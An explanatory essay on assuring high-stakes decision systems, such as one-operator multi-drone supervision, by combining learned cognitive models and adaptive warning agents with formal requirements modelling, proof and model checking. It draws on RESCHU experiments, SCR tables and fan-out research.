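# Combining AI assistance with software engineering assurance in high-stakes decision systems

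## What is a high-stakes decision system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A decision system is software that gathers information about a situation and either chooses an action or helps a person choose one. Police departments that fly several drones at once, air traffic controllers and military staffs all use such systems. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls a system high-stakes when its errors have severe consequences, the situation is uncertain or leaves little time, and people have little chance of reversing an error. To assure such a system is to give evidence that it has a stated property under stated conditions, for example that it always warns the person in charge when two aircraft are on a collision course.

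### Who holds the authority

In some decision systems, a human operator supervises the software, can overrule it, and makes the final choice. *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* (Heitmeyer, Pickett, Leonard and colleagues, 2015) calls such systems human-centric, meaning that they require substantial human oversight and control. It proposes AI methods to improve their performance and formal modelling to obtain assurance, as the same US Naval Research Laboratory team had done in *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (2013).

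Larwood and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with an invented airport. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, an AI component recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or follows their own plan. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, in which a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

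Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company, interprets engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation levels as a scale of authority. At level 10, full automation, the software acts without prior approval. At level 7 it also acts on its own, but it must report to the user what it has done. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes automated air defences that complete an engagement without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set in advance, and decision support software that nominates and ranks targets for people to consider.

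A human approval step does not guarantee human control. Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If recommendations arrive faster than a person can check them, that person keeps formal authority but loses much of it in practice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out that automation also changes what people do, rather than just reducing their work, and can create new demands for coordination.

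### The RESCHU simulator

One operator in charge of several unmanned aircraft is a clear example of such a system. DroneXL (2026) reported that 12 US public safety agencies, including the New York City Police Department, had permission to let one pilot operate up to four drones at once beyond the pilot's line of sight. Scheff, Sadler and colleagues (2025) abbreviate this arrangement to 1:N in *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*. The safe upper limit on N is an open question. A NASA-sponsored working group is looking for the smallest number of operators who can oversee a growing fleet without being overloaded, according to *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

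The Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU) is a computer simulation of this kind of work. MIT developed it to test supervisory tasks such as surveillance, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) sets out the rules of the version the Naval Research Laboratory used in its experiments.

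The screen has a map, a status panel and a camera panel. Five aircraft cross the map at a fixed 5.2 pixels per second, each in a straight line towards one of seven targets. The map also has eighteen circular hazard areas, which damage any aircraft that flies through them. Every four seconds, one hazard area jumps to a random new position, but never within about 50 pixels of an aircraft. The operator can avoid a hazard by adding waypoints to route the aircraft around it or by giving the aircraft a different target.

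When an aircraft reaches its target, the target flashes red until the operator right-clicks the aircraft to start the inspection. A photograph appears in the camera panel, and the operator has to find an object in it, such as a ship or a car. During the search, the operator cannot give commands on the map, but the other aircraft keep flying. Once the operator finds the object, the simulator sends the aircraft to another randomly chosen target. Participants play for ten minutes at a time and are told to prevent as much damage and complete as many inspections as possible.

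Each of these tasks is easy on its own. Lines on the map show whether an aircraft will cross a hazard. But the hazards jump 150 times in a ten-minute session, and any jump can block a path that was clear when the operator last looked. The operator usually has some time to react. In one experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, an average of about 41 seconds passed between a path first crossing a hazard and possible contact. In the worst case there is far less time. An aircraft covers 50 pixels in just under ten seconds, and an operator who has just opened a photograph may be unable to steer for those seconds. Meanwhile, two other aircraft may be waiting at their targets and a third may be heading for a different hazard, and the rules leave the operator to decide which to handle first. Gartenberg and colleagues accept that nobody can rely on the operator to notice every threat.

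Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can manage "fan-out". They estimate it from how long an interaction with one vehicle takes and how long that vehicle can then go without attention. If an aircraft needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly safely for 40, one operator can look after five such aircraft with no time to spare. Any delay lowers the number. Operators take time to decide and to shift their attention, and a vehicle in trouble may have to wait while the operator deals with others.

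### Learned components, cognitive models and adaptive agents

Conventional software is the part of a system that programmers write by hand, such as the rule that moves a RESCHU aircraft in a straight line at a fixed speed. Analysts can specify and examine its behaviour in full. A learned component gets its behaviour from data. Typically, its developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, and a fitting procedure sets those numbers so that the output matches recorded examples. The Naval Research Laboratory team, for instance, derived user models from the recorded behaviour of study participants, then used the models in place of real people to evaluate the design of a software assistant.

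A cognitive model is a computable model of how a person attends, remembers and decides, which researchers use to predict what the person will do. Researchers hoped to use such predictions to relieve people before RESCHU existed. Lebiere, in *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, suggested predicting which situations will overload a person and restructuring the task to avoid them. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, built a model that predicts, during play, when an operator will fail to keep an aircraft out of a hazard. The model is a small equation, not a simulation of a mind. Twice a second, it calculates the probability of damage from how long the operator took to look at the objects involved, how often the operator's gaze rested on irrelevant objects, and the time available before contact. An eye tracker supplies the first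 two inputs.

An adaptive agent is software that changes when or how much it helps, depending on the situation or the operator. The one in RESCHU makes a hazard flash blue when the predicted probability of damage passes a threshold, but it does not steer. Gartenberg and colleagues place this agent in the middle of the automation scale. They go no higher because people can lose track of the situation and grow complacent with more automation.

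An agent can be adaptive without any learned component. Gartenberg and colleagues also tried a version that flashes a hazard as soon as an aircraft's path crosses it, which conventional software can compute from geometry. The version with the cognitive model delays the warning until it predicts that the operator is likely to miss the threat, and that prediction may be wrong.

### Requirements, formal models and proof

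A requirement states what a system must do. *Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (Heitmeyer, 2013) gives two examples for a system that controls several aircraft. The system must notify the operator within half a second if two aircraft are on a collision course, and within one second if an aircraft has no target. To check whether a design meets such a requirement, engineers can build a formal model, a mathematical description of the system's states and the transitions between them that is precise enough for proof.

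A very small system is enough to show how this works. Take a warning light for one aircraft, with two states, Quiet and Alert. The light starts in Quiet, with no hazard in the aircraft's path. At every tick of a clock it reads one input, which is "threat" if the path crosses a hazard and "clear" if it does not, and then follows this table:

| Present state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | clear | Quiet |
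| Quiet | threat | Alert |
| Alert | threat | Alert |
| Alert | clear | Quiet |

The requirement is that the light is in Alert whenever the latest input is "threat". A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the start, and an invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. The engineers want to know whether the requirement is an invariant of the table.

Model checking settles this by automatic, exhaustive search. The search has to pair each state with the latest input, which gives four possible pairs. It begins at Quiet with "clear". Another "clear" changes nothing, and a "threat" leads to Alert with "threat". From that pair, both inputs lead back to pairs already visited, so the search stops. The two pairs it examined cover every sequence of inputs of any length, so the system can never reach the forbidden pair, Quiet with "threat".

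Now suppose a programmer adds a button that puts the light in Quiet whenever the operator presses it. The search now reaches the forbidden pair, and the model checker reports the steps that led there, in which a threat appears and the operator presses the button while the threat persists. Engineers call such a sequence a counterexample. It shows them where to look but not what to change, because the designers may have wanted the button to work that way, in which case the requirement is wrong.

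Theorem proving uses a logical argument to show that a requirement holds, and a computer program checks each step. For the original light, without the button, the argument is an induction. The requirement holds at the start because the latest input is "clear". Each row of the table preserves it, since both rows with the input "threat" end in Alert and the requirement does not apply when the input is "clear". It therefore holds after any number of ticks. Both methods work equally well on a system this small. Five independent lights have 2⁵ = 32 reachable combinations, which are still easy to search. If the model treats an aircraft's position as a real number, however, the position has infinitely many possible values. An inductive argument can cover all of them together, whereas a search cannot check them one at a time.

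Both methods are hard to apply to real systems. Heitmeyer describes a Navy control panel for preparing weapons for launch, whose specification had more than 250 variables and was too large to analyse. Her team instead analysed an abstraction, a simplified model with 55 variables. Such a model can contain violations that the original does not, so the team replayed each counterexample in a simulator to see whether it could really occur. In another project, the team proved that data in one memory area of a device could not influence data in another. The proof covered only a formal model, so the team also had to show that the program code matched the model.

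A proof also depends on the model's assumptions. The table for the warning light assumes that its "threat" input is correct. If a cognitive model supplies that input, the proof still shows that the light comes on whenever the cognitive model reports a threat, but it does not show that the cognitive model reports the threats that exist.

### Performance and assurance

Performance is how well a system does on average. Assurance means having grounds to believe that the system never, or only very rarely, does some specified bad thing. In the first experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues, participants whose warnings pointed to the right hazard averaged 1.86 instances of damage, compared with 3.95 for participants whose warnings flashed on a randomly chosen hazard. This is a large improvement in performance, but it can't support a claim that no aircraft enters a hazard, because some did. The averages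 also don't show whether the warning always came when it should have.

An assured system can also perform badly. A warning light that stays in Alert permanently satisfies the requirement in the example above, and an analyst could prove this in one line, but the light would be useless to operators. This is why an assurance claim has to state which property holds and under what conditions. "The system is safe" is too vague to prove or refute, but an analyst can check the claim "Whenever a path crosses a hazard, that hazard flashes within half a second, provided that the position data are correct."

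Accuracy is a measure of performance. Larwood and colleagues define it as the probability of an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given distribution. They treat robustness separately, as whether performance declines gracefully for inputs near the edge of what the designers planned for, or slightly beyond it. A component can be very accurate but not robust, because inputs near the edge are rare and contribute little to the average.

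Testing has a similar weakness because it shows only what the system did on the inputs somebody tried, and rare failures tend to need a combination of events that nobody thought to try. Heitmeyer cites a case from the war in Afghanistan. A US soldier entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, saw the low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades. Testing the targeting function and the battery change separately would have found no fault. More testing helps, but supporting a claim of a lower failure rate takes more failure-free trials.

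Careful expert review can also miss errors. Two independent teams had reviewed the requirements for a Navy aircraft's flight program by hand before Heitmeyer's group ran an automatic check on them. The check found 17 missing cases (inputs for which the document prescribed no behaviour) in 36 function definitions, and 57 places in 4,319 logical expressions where the document allowed more than one outcome. Such checks take seconds to minutes, but they need written rules, which don't exist for the fitted part of a learned component.

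## Why combine learned assistance with formal modelling?

Nobody knows how to write a rule by hand that predicts when a particular operator is about to miss a hazard. Developers can fit a model that predicts this, but then they have no written rule to check. When *High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* appeared in 2013, there was no established way to build a system that could both predict such lapses and be checked against written rules. Researchers had done much work on agents, cognitive science and formal methods, but it was unclear how to combine the models from these fields. The Naval Research Laboratory team, which had experts from all three, proposed a development process that uses each kind of method for a different task.

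### Which method does which job

The cognitive model, adaptive agent and user models are used to improve performance, and formal modelling and analysis to provide assurance. *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* keeps this division, describes a new method for generating the formal model, and adds a pilot study of how much help different users need.

*Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Heitmeyer and Leonard, 2015) gives a reason to combine learned assistance with formal modelling. It distinguishes system trust, a person's confidence that the system behaves as intended, from operational trust, confidence that it helps with the assigned task. A warning system could merit either kind of trust without the other. It might follow its specification exactly and still distract the operator, or be useful on most days and fail badly on one.

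The formal model contributes to both kinds of trust. Analysts can prove properties of it (verification), and people who know the work can run it as a simulation and say whether it behaves as they wanted (validation).

The learned and formal parts connect wherever a prediction changes what the system does. In RESCHU, a hazard flashes when the predicted probability of damage passes the threshold. A formal model can treat crossing the threshold as an ordinary event and specify what must follow, without describing how the probability was calculated.

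### Building a formal model from scenarios

Few projects have a formal model. Heitmeyer and Leonard report that practitioners find formal notations difficult and doubt that formal models scale or justify their cost. However, many practitioners do write scenarios, which are short accounts of how users, software and surroundings interact. A common notation for scenarios is the Message Sequence Chart, which has a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. According to Heitmeyer, these charts fall short as a basis for analysis because they have no variables for the system's state and no way to express a guard (a condition that must hold before a step can happen), and because it is unclear how to combine several charts into one description.

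The team therefore designed its own scenario language, the Moded Scenarios Description. It has three parts:

- Event Sequence Charts look like Message Sequence Charts and show who sends which event to whom.
- A Mode Diagram shows the system's modes and the transitions between them. A mode is a group of states in which the system behaves in a similar way. The ArduPilot drone controller, for example, has six navigation modes in flight, and the current mode determines how it calculates pitch and throttle.
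- A Scenario Constraint gives the starting values of the variables, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the properties that the system must have.

Numbers link steps in the charts to transitions in the Mode Diagram. Engineers write all three parts by hand, and a tool then generates the formal model.

The generated model uses the notation of Software Cost Reduction (SCR), a method for writing requirements as tables. Engineers have used SCR on large systems. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) reports that Lockheed used it in 1994 to specify the C-130J transport aircraft's flight program, which had more than 250,000 lines of code.

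An SCR model has monitored variables, which the system reads, and controlled variables, which it sets. One function takes the current mode and an event, and gives the next mode. For each controlled variable, the synthesis produces another function that takes the mode and an event, and gives the variable's new value. If M is the set of modes, E the set of events and V the set of values that the variable can have, the two kinds of function have these forms:

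- next mode: M × E → M
- new value of a controlled variable: M × E → V

An event is a change in a condition. Heitmeyer's *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* defines @T(c) as the event that condition c becomes true, or ¬c ∧ c′, where c is the value in the current state and c′ the value in the next. @F(c) is the event that c becomes false. Engineers can add a guard by writing @T(c) WHEN d, which means c becomes true while d already holds.

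Once the tables exist, a consistency checker examines them for mistakes that would be wrong in any system, so it needs no knowledge of drones or hazards. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, list type errors, circular definitions, missing cases and nondeterminism, where the tables allow two different outcomes for the same event. Analysts then check the properties specific to the application, which somebody must first write down.

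### An example: rerouting around a hazard

The RESCHU agent warns the operator but does not steer the aircraft. Suppose designers want the software to propose a detour as well, on the condition that "no aircraft is rerouted without the operator's confirmation". They start with two scenarios for a single aircraft. In the first, the operator accepts the detour. In the second, the hazard jumps away before the operator has decided.

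| Scenario | Step | From | To | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Map | Software | A hazard lies across the path |
| 1 | 2 | Software | Operator | Proposes a detour |
| 1 | 3 | Operator | Software | Confirms |
| 1 | 4 | Software | Aircraft | Sends the detour |
| 1 | 5 | Aircraft | Software | Passes the last waypoint of the detour |
| 2 | 1 | Map | Software | A hazard lies across the path |
| 2 | 2 | Software | Operator | Proposes a detour |
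| 2 | 3 | Map | Software | The path is clear |
| 2 | 4 | Software | Operator | Withdraws the proposal |

Three modes are enough for these scenarios: Cruise, Proposal (a detour is on the screen) and Detour (the aircraft is flying one). There are also three monitored conditions. Threat is true while a hazard lies across the aircraft's current path, Confirm becomes true when the operator presses a button, and Passed becomes true when the aircraft reaches the last waypoint of the detour. SCR would use separate tables for the modes and the controlled variables, but a system this small fits into one:

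| Present mode | Event | Next mode | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | @T(Threat) | Proposal | Shows a detour |
| Proposal | @T(Confirm) | Detour | Sends the detour to the aircraft |
| Proposal | @F(Threat) | Cruise | Removes the detour from the screen |
| Detour | @T(Passed) | Cruise | Nothing |

To state the requirement as an invariant, the designers need a variable, which they call Approved, to record whether the operator has agreed. It starts as false, becomes true when the operator confirms in Proposal mode, and returns to false whenever a new detour appears on the screen. The invariant is that Approved is true whenever the mode is Detour.

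The proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start because the mode is Cruise. Only the second row leads into Detour, and the event in that row sets Approved to true. Nothing resets Approved while the aircraft stays in Detour, because a new proposal can appear only in Cruise. The invariant therefore holds after any number of events.

The proof doesn't depend on how the software chooses the detour, so a learned component could choose it and decide how to present it to this particular operator without changing the proof. However, a detour through a second hazard would also satisfy the invariant.

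The table is still incomplete. Three modes and four events make twelve pairs, but the two scenarios cover only four. In SCR, the mode stays the same when no row applies. This is harmless for most of the other eight pairs: if the operator presses Confirm with no proposal on the screen, nothing should happen. But it is a problem for Detour with @T(Threat), when a hazard appears on the detour itself and the software proposes nothing. If the aircraft survives and returns to Cruise with another hazard still ahead, the software may again propose nothing, because @T(Threat) occurs only when Threat becomes true, and Threat has been true all along. The designers can repair this by adding a fifth row that leads from Detour back to Proposal. The proof still works, because the second row remains the only way into Detour, and the new row resets Approved at the same moment as the mode leaves Detour.

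Suppose somebody adds a third scenario, in which the operator is searching a photograph, the aircraft is three seconds from the hazard, and the software sends the detour without waiting for approval. This adds another row leading from Proposal to Detour, and a model checker at once finds a counterexample in which a hazard appears, the time runs down, and the aircraft is in Detour with Approved still false. The analysis shows that the scenario conflicts with the requirement, but the designers have to choose which to change. They can delete the scenario and accept that a busy operator will sometimes lose an aircraft, or they can change the requirement to allow an exception in the last three seconds.

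The third scenario also needs a clock. Saeedloei and Kluźniak point out in *From Scenarios to Timed Automata* that most methods for generating models from scenarios produce plain state machines, which are less useful for reasoning about time. Their method produces state machines with clocks. One of their examples is a cash machine whose customer must enter a PIN between 5 and 60 seconds after inserting the card. SCR models can treat time as a monitored variable, as Heitmeyer does in a model of an aircraft's altitude switch.

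### The argument for the combination

The case for using both kinds of method has five premises:

1. Some errors of the system would be so costly that its builders need grounds to believe they will never happen, or almost never.
2. One person supervising several aircraft will miss things, and help that suits the person and the moment would prevent some of those errors.
3. Such help depends on predicting what the operator will do, and the best available predictions come from fitting a model to data.
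4. A good fit to data supports a claim about average performance, but does not show that a specified error can't happen.
5. Formal analysis can show that a specified error can't happen in a model, provided that someone has written down the behaviour that matters.

Designers should therefore use learned components to help the operator, keep the behaviour behind the most serious errors in conventional software, and prove properties of that part. This conclusion depends on the fifth premise holding for the errors named in the first. It holds for rerouting without confirmation, because a few lines of written logic decide whether the software sends a detour. It holds less clearly for a warning that comes too late because the cognitive model was wrong about the operator.

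#### Leaving out the learned parts

Designers could reject the third premise and write the whole system by hand, which would let them specify all of its software. SCR's record suggests that this is practical for large programs, and the hazard warning already has a hand-written version. The version with a cognitive model can hold back a warning that the operator needed, which the hand-written version never does if its position data is correct. A learned component thus adds a new way for the system to fail, and its supporters have to show that the benefit outweighs this risk.

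This is a strong argument, and answering it requires experiments with operators rather than formal analysis. However, the hand-written rule assumes that an extra warning does no harm. Several warnings may compete for the operator's attention at once, and some will concern threats the operator has already seen. If experiments showed that operators cope just as well with the extra warnings, the hand-written system would be the better choice.

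#### Using learned parts with testing only

Designers could instead keep the learned parts and drop the formal model. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) provides much of the case for this. Shaw argues that engineers mostly work until a result is good enough for its purpose, and that they are often right to do so because handling a failure can cost less than preventing it.

Testing can also cover things that a proof leaves out, because a test can run the actual program with real sensors and a real operator, whereas a proof covers a model. Shaw recalls the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration file crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its program code months earlier, but the fault was in the data. The fitted numbers in a learned component are also data, so a proof about the surrounding code would not examine them, but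 a test of the complete system might.

Shaw says that the required level of confidence should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because people are less likely to notice a developing problem in a highly automated system. She doesn't conclude that testing is always enough. Failures in multi-aircraft supervision can have serious consequences, and the operators are often too busy to catch problems reliably.

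She also wants engineers to decide how much confidence each important property needs. This suits the rerouting example, where trials can test whether operators find the proposed detours useful, and a proof can establish whether the software can ever send one without confirmation. The proof takes only a few lines and covers every order of events that the model allows.

### Behaviours that nobody thought of

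A formal model built from scenarios seems to omit whatever the scenarios omit. Uchitel, Kramer and Magee, in *Synthesis of Behavioral Models from Scenarios*, call a scenario a partial story, and a set of partial stories may still be incomplete. Heitmeyer and Leonard accept this, describing models generated from scenarios as "inherently incomplete". How serious the omissions are depends on what is missing.

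Some gaps involve only terms that the model already defines. The hazard that jumps onto the detour is one example, because the designers had defined both the mode and the event but had not considered them together. A computer can quickly list every such pair. People still have to review the list, which grows with the number of modes and events, but they no longer have to think of the cases themselves.

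Combining scenarios can cause other problems. Saeedloei and Kluźniak describe what happens when one scenario passes through the mode in which another begins. If a tool merges the two at that point, the model can follow the first scenario as far as that mode and then switch to the second, even though nobody described that sequence. Their method prevents such a merge unless the engineers add a further scenario that ends in the shared mode. It also requires every scenario to start either in the system's initial mode or in a mode that can be reached through other scenarios. *Incremental elaboration of scenario-based specifications and behavior models using implied scenarios* instead describes a tool that looks for these unplanned sequences, leaving engineers to decide whether each one is acceptable.

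The rerouting table allows a sequence that neither scenario includes. A hazard appears, the software proposes a detour, and the operator reads it and then glances at another aircraft. The hazard jumps away and the proposal disappears. A few seconds later, a different hazard lands on the path, and a new proposal appears in the same place on the screen. The operator looks back and presses Confirm, meaning to accept the first detour. The invariant holds throughout, because the operator pressed Confirm after the second proposal appeared.

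The hardest gaps to find involve events for which the model has no variable. The rerouting table has no variable for a lost radio link, so checking the table will not reveal that this case is missing. Heitmeyer cites a real case from 2010, when a Navy Fire Scout drone flew into restricted airspace near Washington after its operators lost contact with it. Its software was supposed to return it directly to the airfield.

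Engineers can reduce this risk by considering faults in a separate step. In the altitude switch model, Heitmeyer first defines the normal behaviour, then adds a fault mode, the variables that detect a fault, and the transitions into and out of the new mode. Proof rules automatically carry many properties of the normal model over to the extended one, so the engineers don't have to prove them again.

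Simulation can reveal further errors. Heitmeyer and Leonard connected a simulator of their formal model, which acted as the controller of a bomb-disposal robot, to a three-dimensional simulator of the robot's surroundings. The robot was supposed to unload any explosives before it came home. During a run, the software reported that the robot was violating this property by bringing the explosives back. Heitmeyer also mentions a real incident in which an unmanned ground vehicle dragged an improvised bomb towards a disposal team.

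None of these methods can show that the list of variables is complete, but the alternatives have the same weakness. A test suite covers only scenarios that somebody thought of, and training data contain only situations that somebody recorded. A formal model at least has a written list of variables, which a drone pilot or a radio engineer can read and criticise.

### What formal modelling costs

The other common objection to formal modelling is its cost. *Automatically Learning Formal Models* (2020), which reports a case from autonomous driving, describes building formal models by hand as expensive and error-prone, and as intractable for large systems.

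The time needed for formal modelling and verification varied widely across the Naval Research Laboratory's own projects. In work on fault-handling software for the International Space Station, writing a formal model exposed two serious errors in less than a week, including requirements that had switched the actions for two modes. Translating the Navy weapons control panel into a formal model took up to two weeks, and model checking then showed that the specification violated all six of its safety properties. The project on separating areas of memory covered much more, from gathering requirements to showing that the program code matched the model. Its shortest step took more than two weeks, and its longest took years.

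A team that models its requirements and checks them automatically may therefore spend only weeks, whereas linking the model to the finished code can take months or years. Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) also say, in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, that users of their method need no advanced mathematical training. Lockheed Martin has used the SCR tools at three sites since 1999 and was supporting almost 1,500 models by 2015, which is some evidence that companies find modelling and checking requirements worthwhile. But these figures come from the developers of SCR, who chose which projects to present, and they don't show what spending the same money on testing would have achieved.

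#### Automating the work

AI systems can now write specifications, code and proofs, which removes much of the labour that made formal methods expensive in 2013. Proofs are especially suitable because a proof checker examines each step and rejects incorrect proofs, so engineers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote them. An AI system can also try many times, since failed attempts don't make a proof that passes the checker any less valid.

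Some of the effort can be saved without AI. *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* (2025) starts from the risk analysis that developers of a safety-critical system have to carry out anyway. Its tool turns the results into logical formulas, then generates a behaviour model that satisfies them by construction. The example is a simplified adaptive cruise control. Developers no longer write the formulas by hand, which is slow and error-prone, but any danger missed in the risk analysis will also be missing from the formulas.

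Making code easier to produce can also increase the need for models. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu et al., 2026) describes a document-accessibility system that Davis developed in about 20 weeks, mostly by directing AI coding agents. Six to eight agents worked in parallel and made about 200 changes a day, too many for one engineer to review, and quality fell as the system grew. In response, the project added explicit models and automatic checks. The share of the program that no model covered fell from 56% to about 8% over nine stages of modelling. The checks caught six cases of one kind of mismatch between model and code, and that kind of mismatch did not recur while the agents built 56 more features.

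By the end of the project, the tests, models and other supporting material were about three times the size of the program. A human team would rarely produce that much. However, this is only one project, and most of its checks were far weaker than a proof. Davis and colleagues present it as a basis for a theory, not as evidence that the models caused the improvement. They expect code to become plentiful, but the ability to choose useful models and decide what evidence to accept to remain scarce.

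#### Choosing the right specification

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formula, but not that the formula expresses what people need. Shaw treats checking the formula against those needs as a separate and particularly difficult step, because it requires knowledge of both the software and the world in which people will use it. Much of that knowledge is unwritten. She recalls a chemical plant where moving the monitoring into a central control room gave less control than expected. Experienced operators had been noticing new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant, and nobody had included those signals in the design. An AI system that learns from documents would have no access to them either.

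Automation can make a poor specification more dangerous because it quickly produces a proof that looks conclusive. Engineers would soon notice software that satisfied the rerouting invariant by never rerouting aircraft. It is harder to notice the problem when an operator confirms the wrong detour, because the software works, the proof is valid, and the requirement is written as the designers intended.

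The designers could fix this by replacing the Confirm button with a click on the proposed path itself, so that a click meant for the first detour would usually miss the second. They would also have to rewrite the invariant so that each confirmation belongs to a particular detour. An AI system could make both changes and prove the new invariant. But somebody first has to realise that operators look away between reading a proposal and accepting it, and people who have watched operators at work are the most likely to know that.

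## Does the learned assistance help the operator?

The Naval Research Laboratory team published several experiments on this question between 2013 and 2015. The team's prediction model grew out of research on fan-out.

### How many vehicles one person can control

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate fan-out from two averages. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to peak performance. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so fan-out (FO) is:

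FO = NT/IT + 1

In the earlier example, with 10 seconds of attention and 40 of safe flight, one operator can manage 40/10 + 1 = 5 robots. If the designer sets a higher performance threshold, the neglect time is shorter and the operator can manage fewer robots. Cluttered surroundings also shorten the neglect time.

The formula assumes that every vehicle gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time (WT):

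FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't know the vehicle is in trouble. If each aircraft in the example waits 10 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 5 to 40/20 + 1 = 3. In a simulation with four aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator only handled exceptions, the cut was 36%.

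Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. They also cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each aircraft takes 10 seconds in every 50, so a fourth aircraft already puts the operator above 70%.

The formula also treats the vehicles as independent. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating mission-critical operations, cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, though that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. For one person to supervise 100 independent robots that each need 10 seconds of attention, the neglect time would have to be 990 seconds. In the proposal, the person therefore sets goals and limits, deals with exceptions and authorises actions, while the aircraft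 coordinate their own movements.

### Turning fan-out into a real-time prediction

Fan-out is an average for a whole system. It can help a designer decide how many aircraft to assign to one person, but it doesn't reveal which aircraft that person is about to neglect. For this purpose, Breslow and colleagues turned three of its terms into quantities that a computer can measure during play:

| Term in the fan-out formula | Input to the overload model |
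|---|---|
| Waiting because attention is elsewhere | *a*: how long the operator took to look at the objects involved |
| Waiting in a queue | *q*: how many times the operator's gaze rested on irrelevant objects |
| Neglect time | *n*: time from the path first crossing the hazard to predicted contact |

The overload model has the form *p* = *f*(*a*, *q*, *n*), where *p* is the probability of damage. Suppose two aircraft are each 30 seconds from a hazard. The operator looked at the first as soon as its path crossed the hazard, and has since looked at other parts of the screen but not at the second aircraft. A rule based only on geometry treats the two alike, whereas the model can give the second a higher probability of damage.

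The eye tracker took 250 readings a second, and Gartenberg and colleagues counted a fixation when 60 milliseconds of readings fell within a radius of 50 pixels. Eye tracking records where people look, which is only a rough guide to what they have understood. An operator can look at an aircraft without registering the danger, or notice the danger and then forget it.

Breslow and colleagues found that the model also predicted well in variants of the original task. When the model triggered cues, the damage rate was half that of a control condition without cues. This difference is the most direct evidence that the learned assistance helped operators.

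### Setting the alarm threshold

Someone has to choose the probability at which a hazard flashes. Suppose aircraft paths cross hazards 100 times, and the operator would miss ten of these threats without help. With a low threshold, the system might give 40 cues and catch nine of the ten, but the other 31 cues would be unnecessary. A high threshold might reduce this to 12 cues, only six of them unnecessary, but the operator would still miss four threats. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better predictor.

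The right threshold depends on what each error costs. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, a cue is worth giving when the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If damage to an aircraft is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary flash, the threshold should be 1/20, or 0.05. This assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate, that a cue always prevents the damage, and that false alarms don't change how people respond to later cues.

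The threshold also affects timing, because the estimated probability can rise while the operator keeps looking elsewhere. A higher threshold then delays the cue and leaves less time to steer. At a threshold of zero, every hazard flashes as soon as a path crosses it, as it does under the hand-written rule.

Designers can soften the trade-off by using more than one threshold. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses two in a search and rescue simulation, where a neural network looks for victims in the drones' images. If the network's confidence passes the higher threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it passes only the lower one, the drone scans the spot again and sends an alert that expires, so a busy operator can ignore it. The operator still has to approve each suspected victim, because such networks mistake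 rocks and tree limbs for people and also miss real victims.

### Accurate and misplaced cues

The first experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether it matters that the cue points to the right hazard. Twenty-nine undergraduates took part, and the team analysed data from 22. After a tutorial and practice, each participant played two ten-minute sessions. In one group, the cue was a flash on the hazard that the model identified as a threat. In the other, the model still determined when to flash a cue, but the simulator chose one of the 18 hazards at random. Both groups therefore received about the same number of cues, with the same timing.

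Damage occurred an average of 1.86 times with accurate cues and 3.95 times with misplaced ones, a significant difference (*p* < 0.05). Participants looked at 61% of the accurate cues but only 25% of the misplaced ones. After looking at the aircraft in danger, its target or the hazard, they resolved the danger 97% of the time in the accurate-cue group and 87% in the misplaced-cue group. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the accurate cues.

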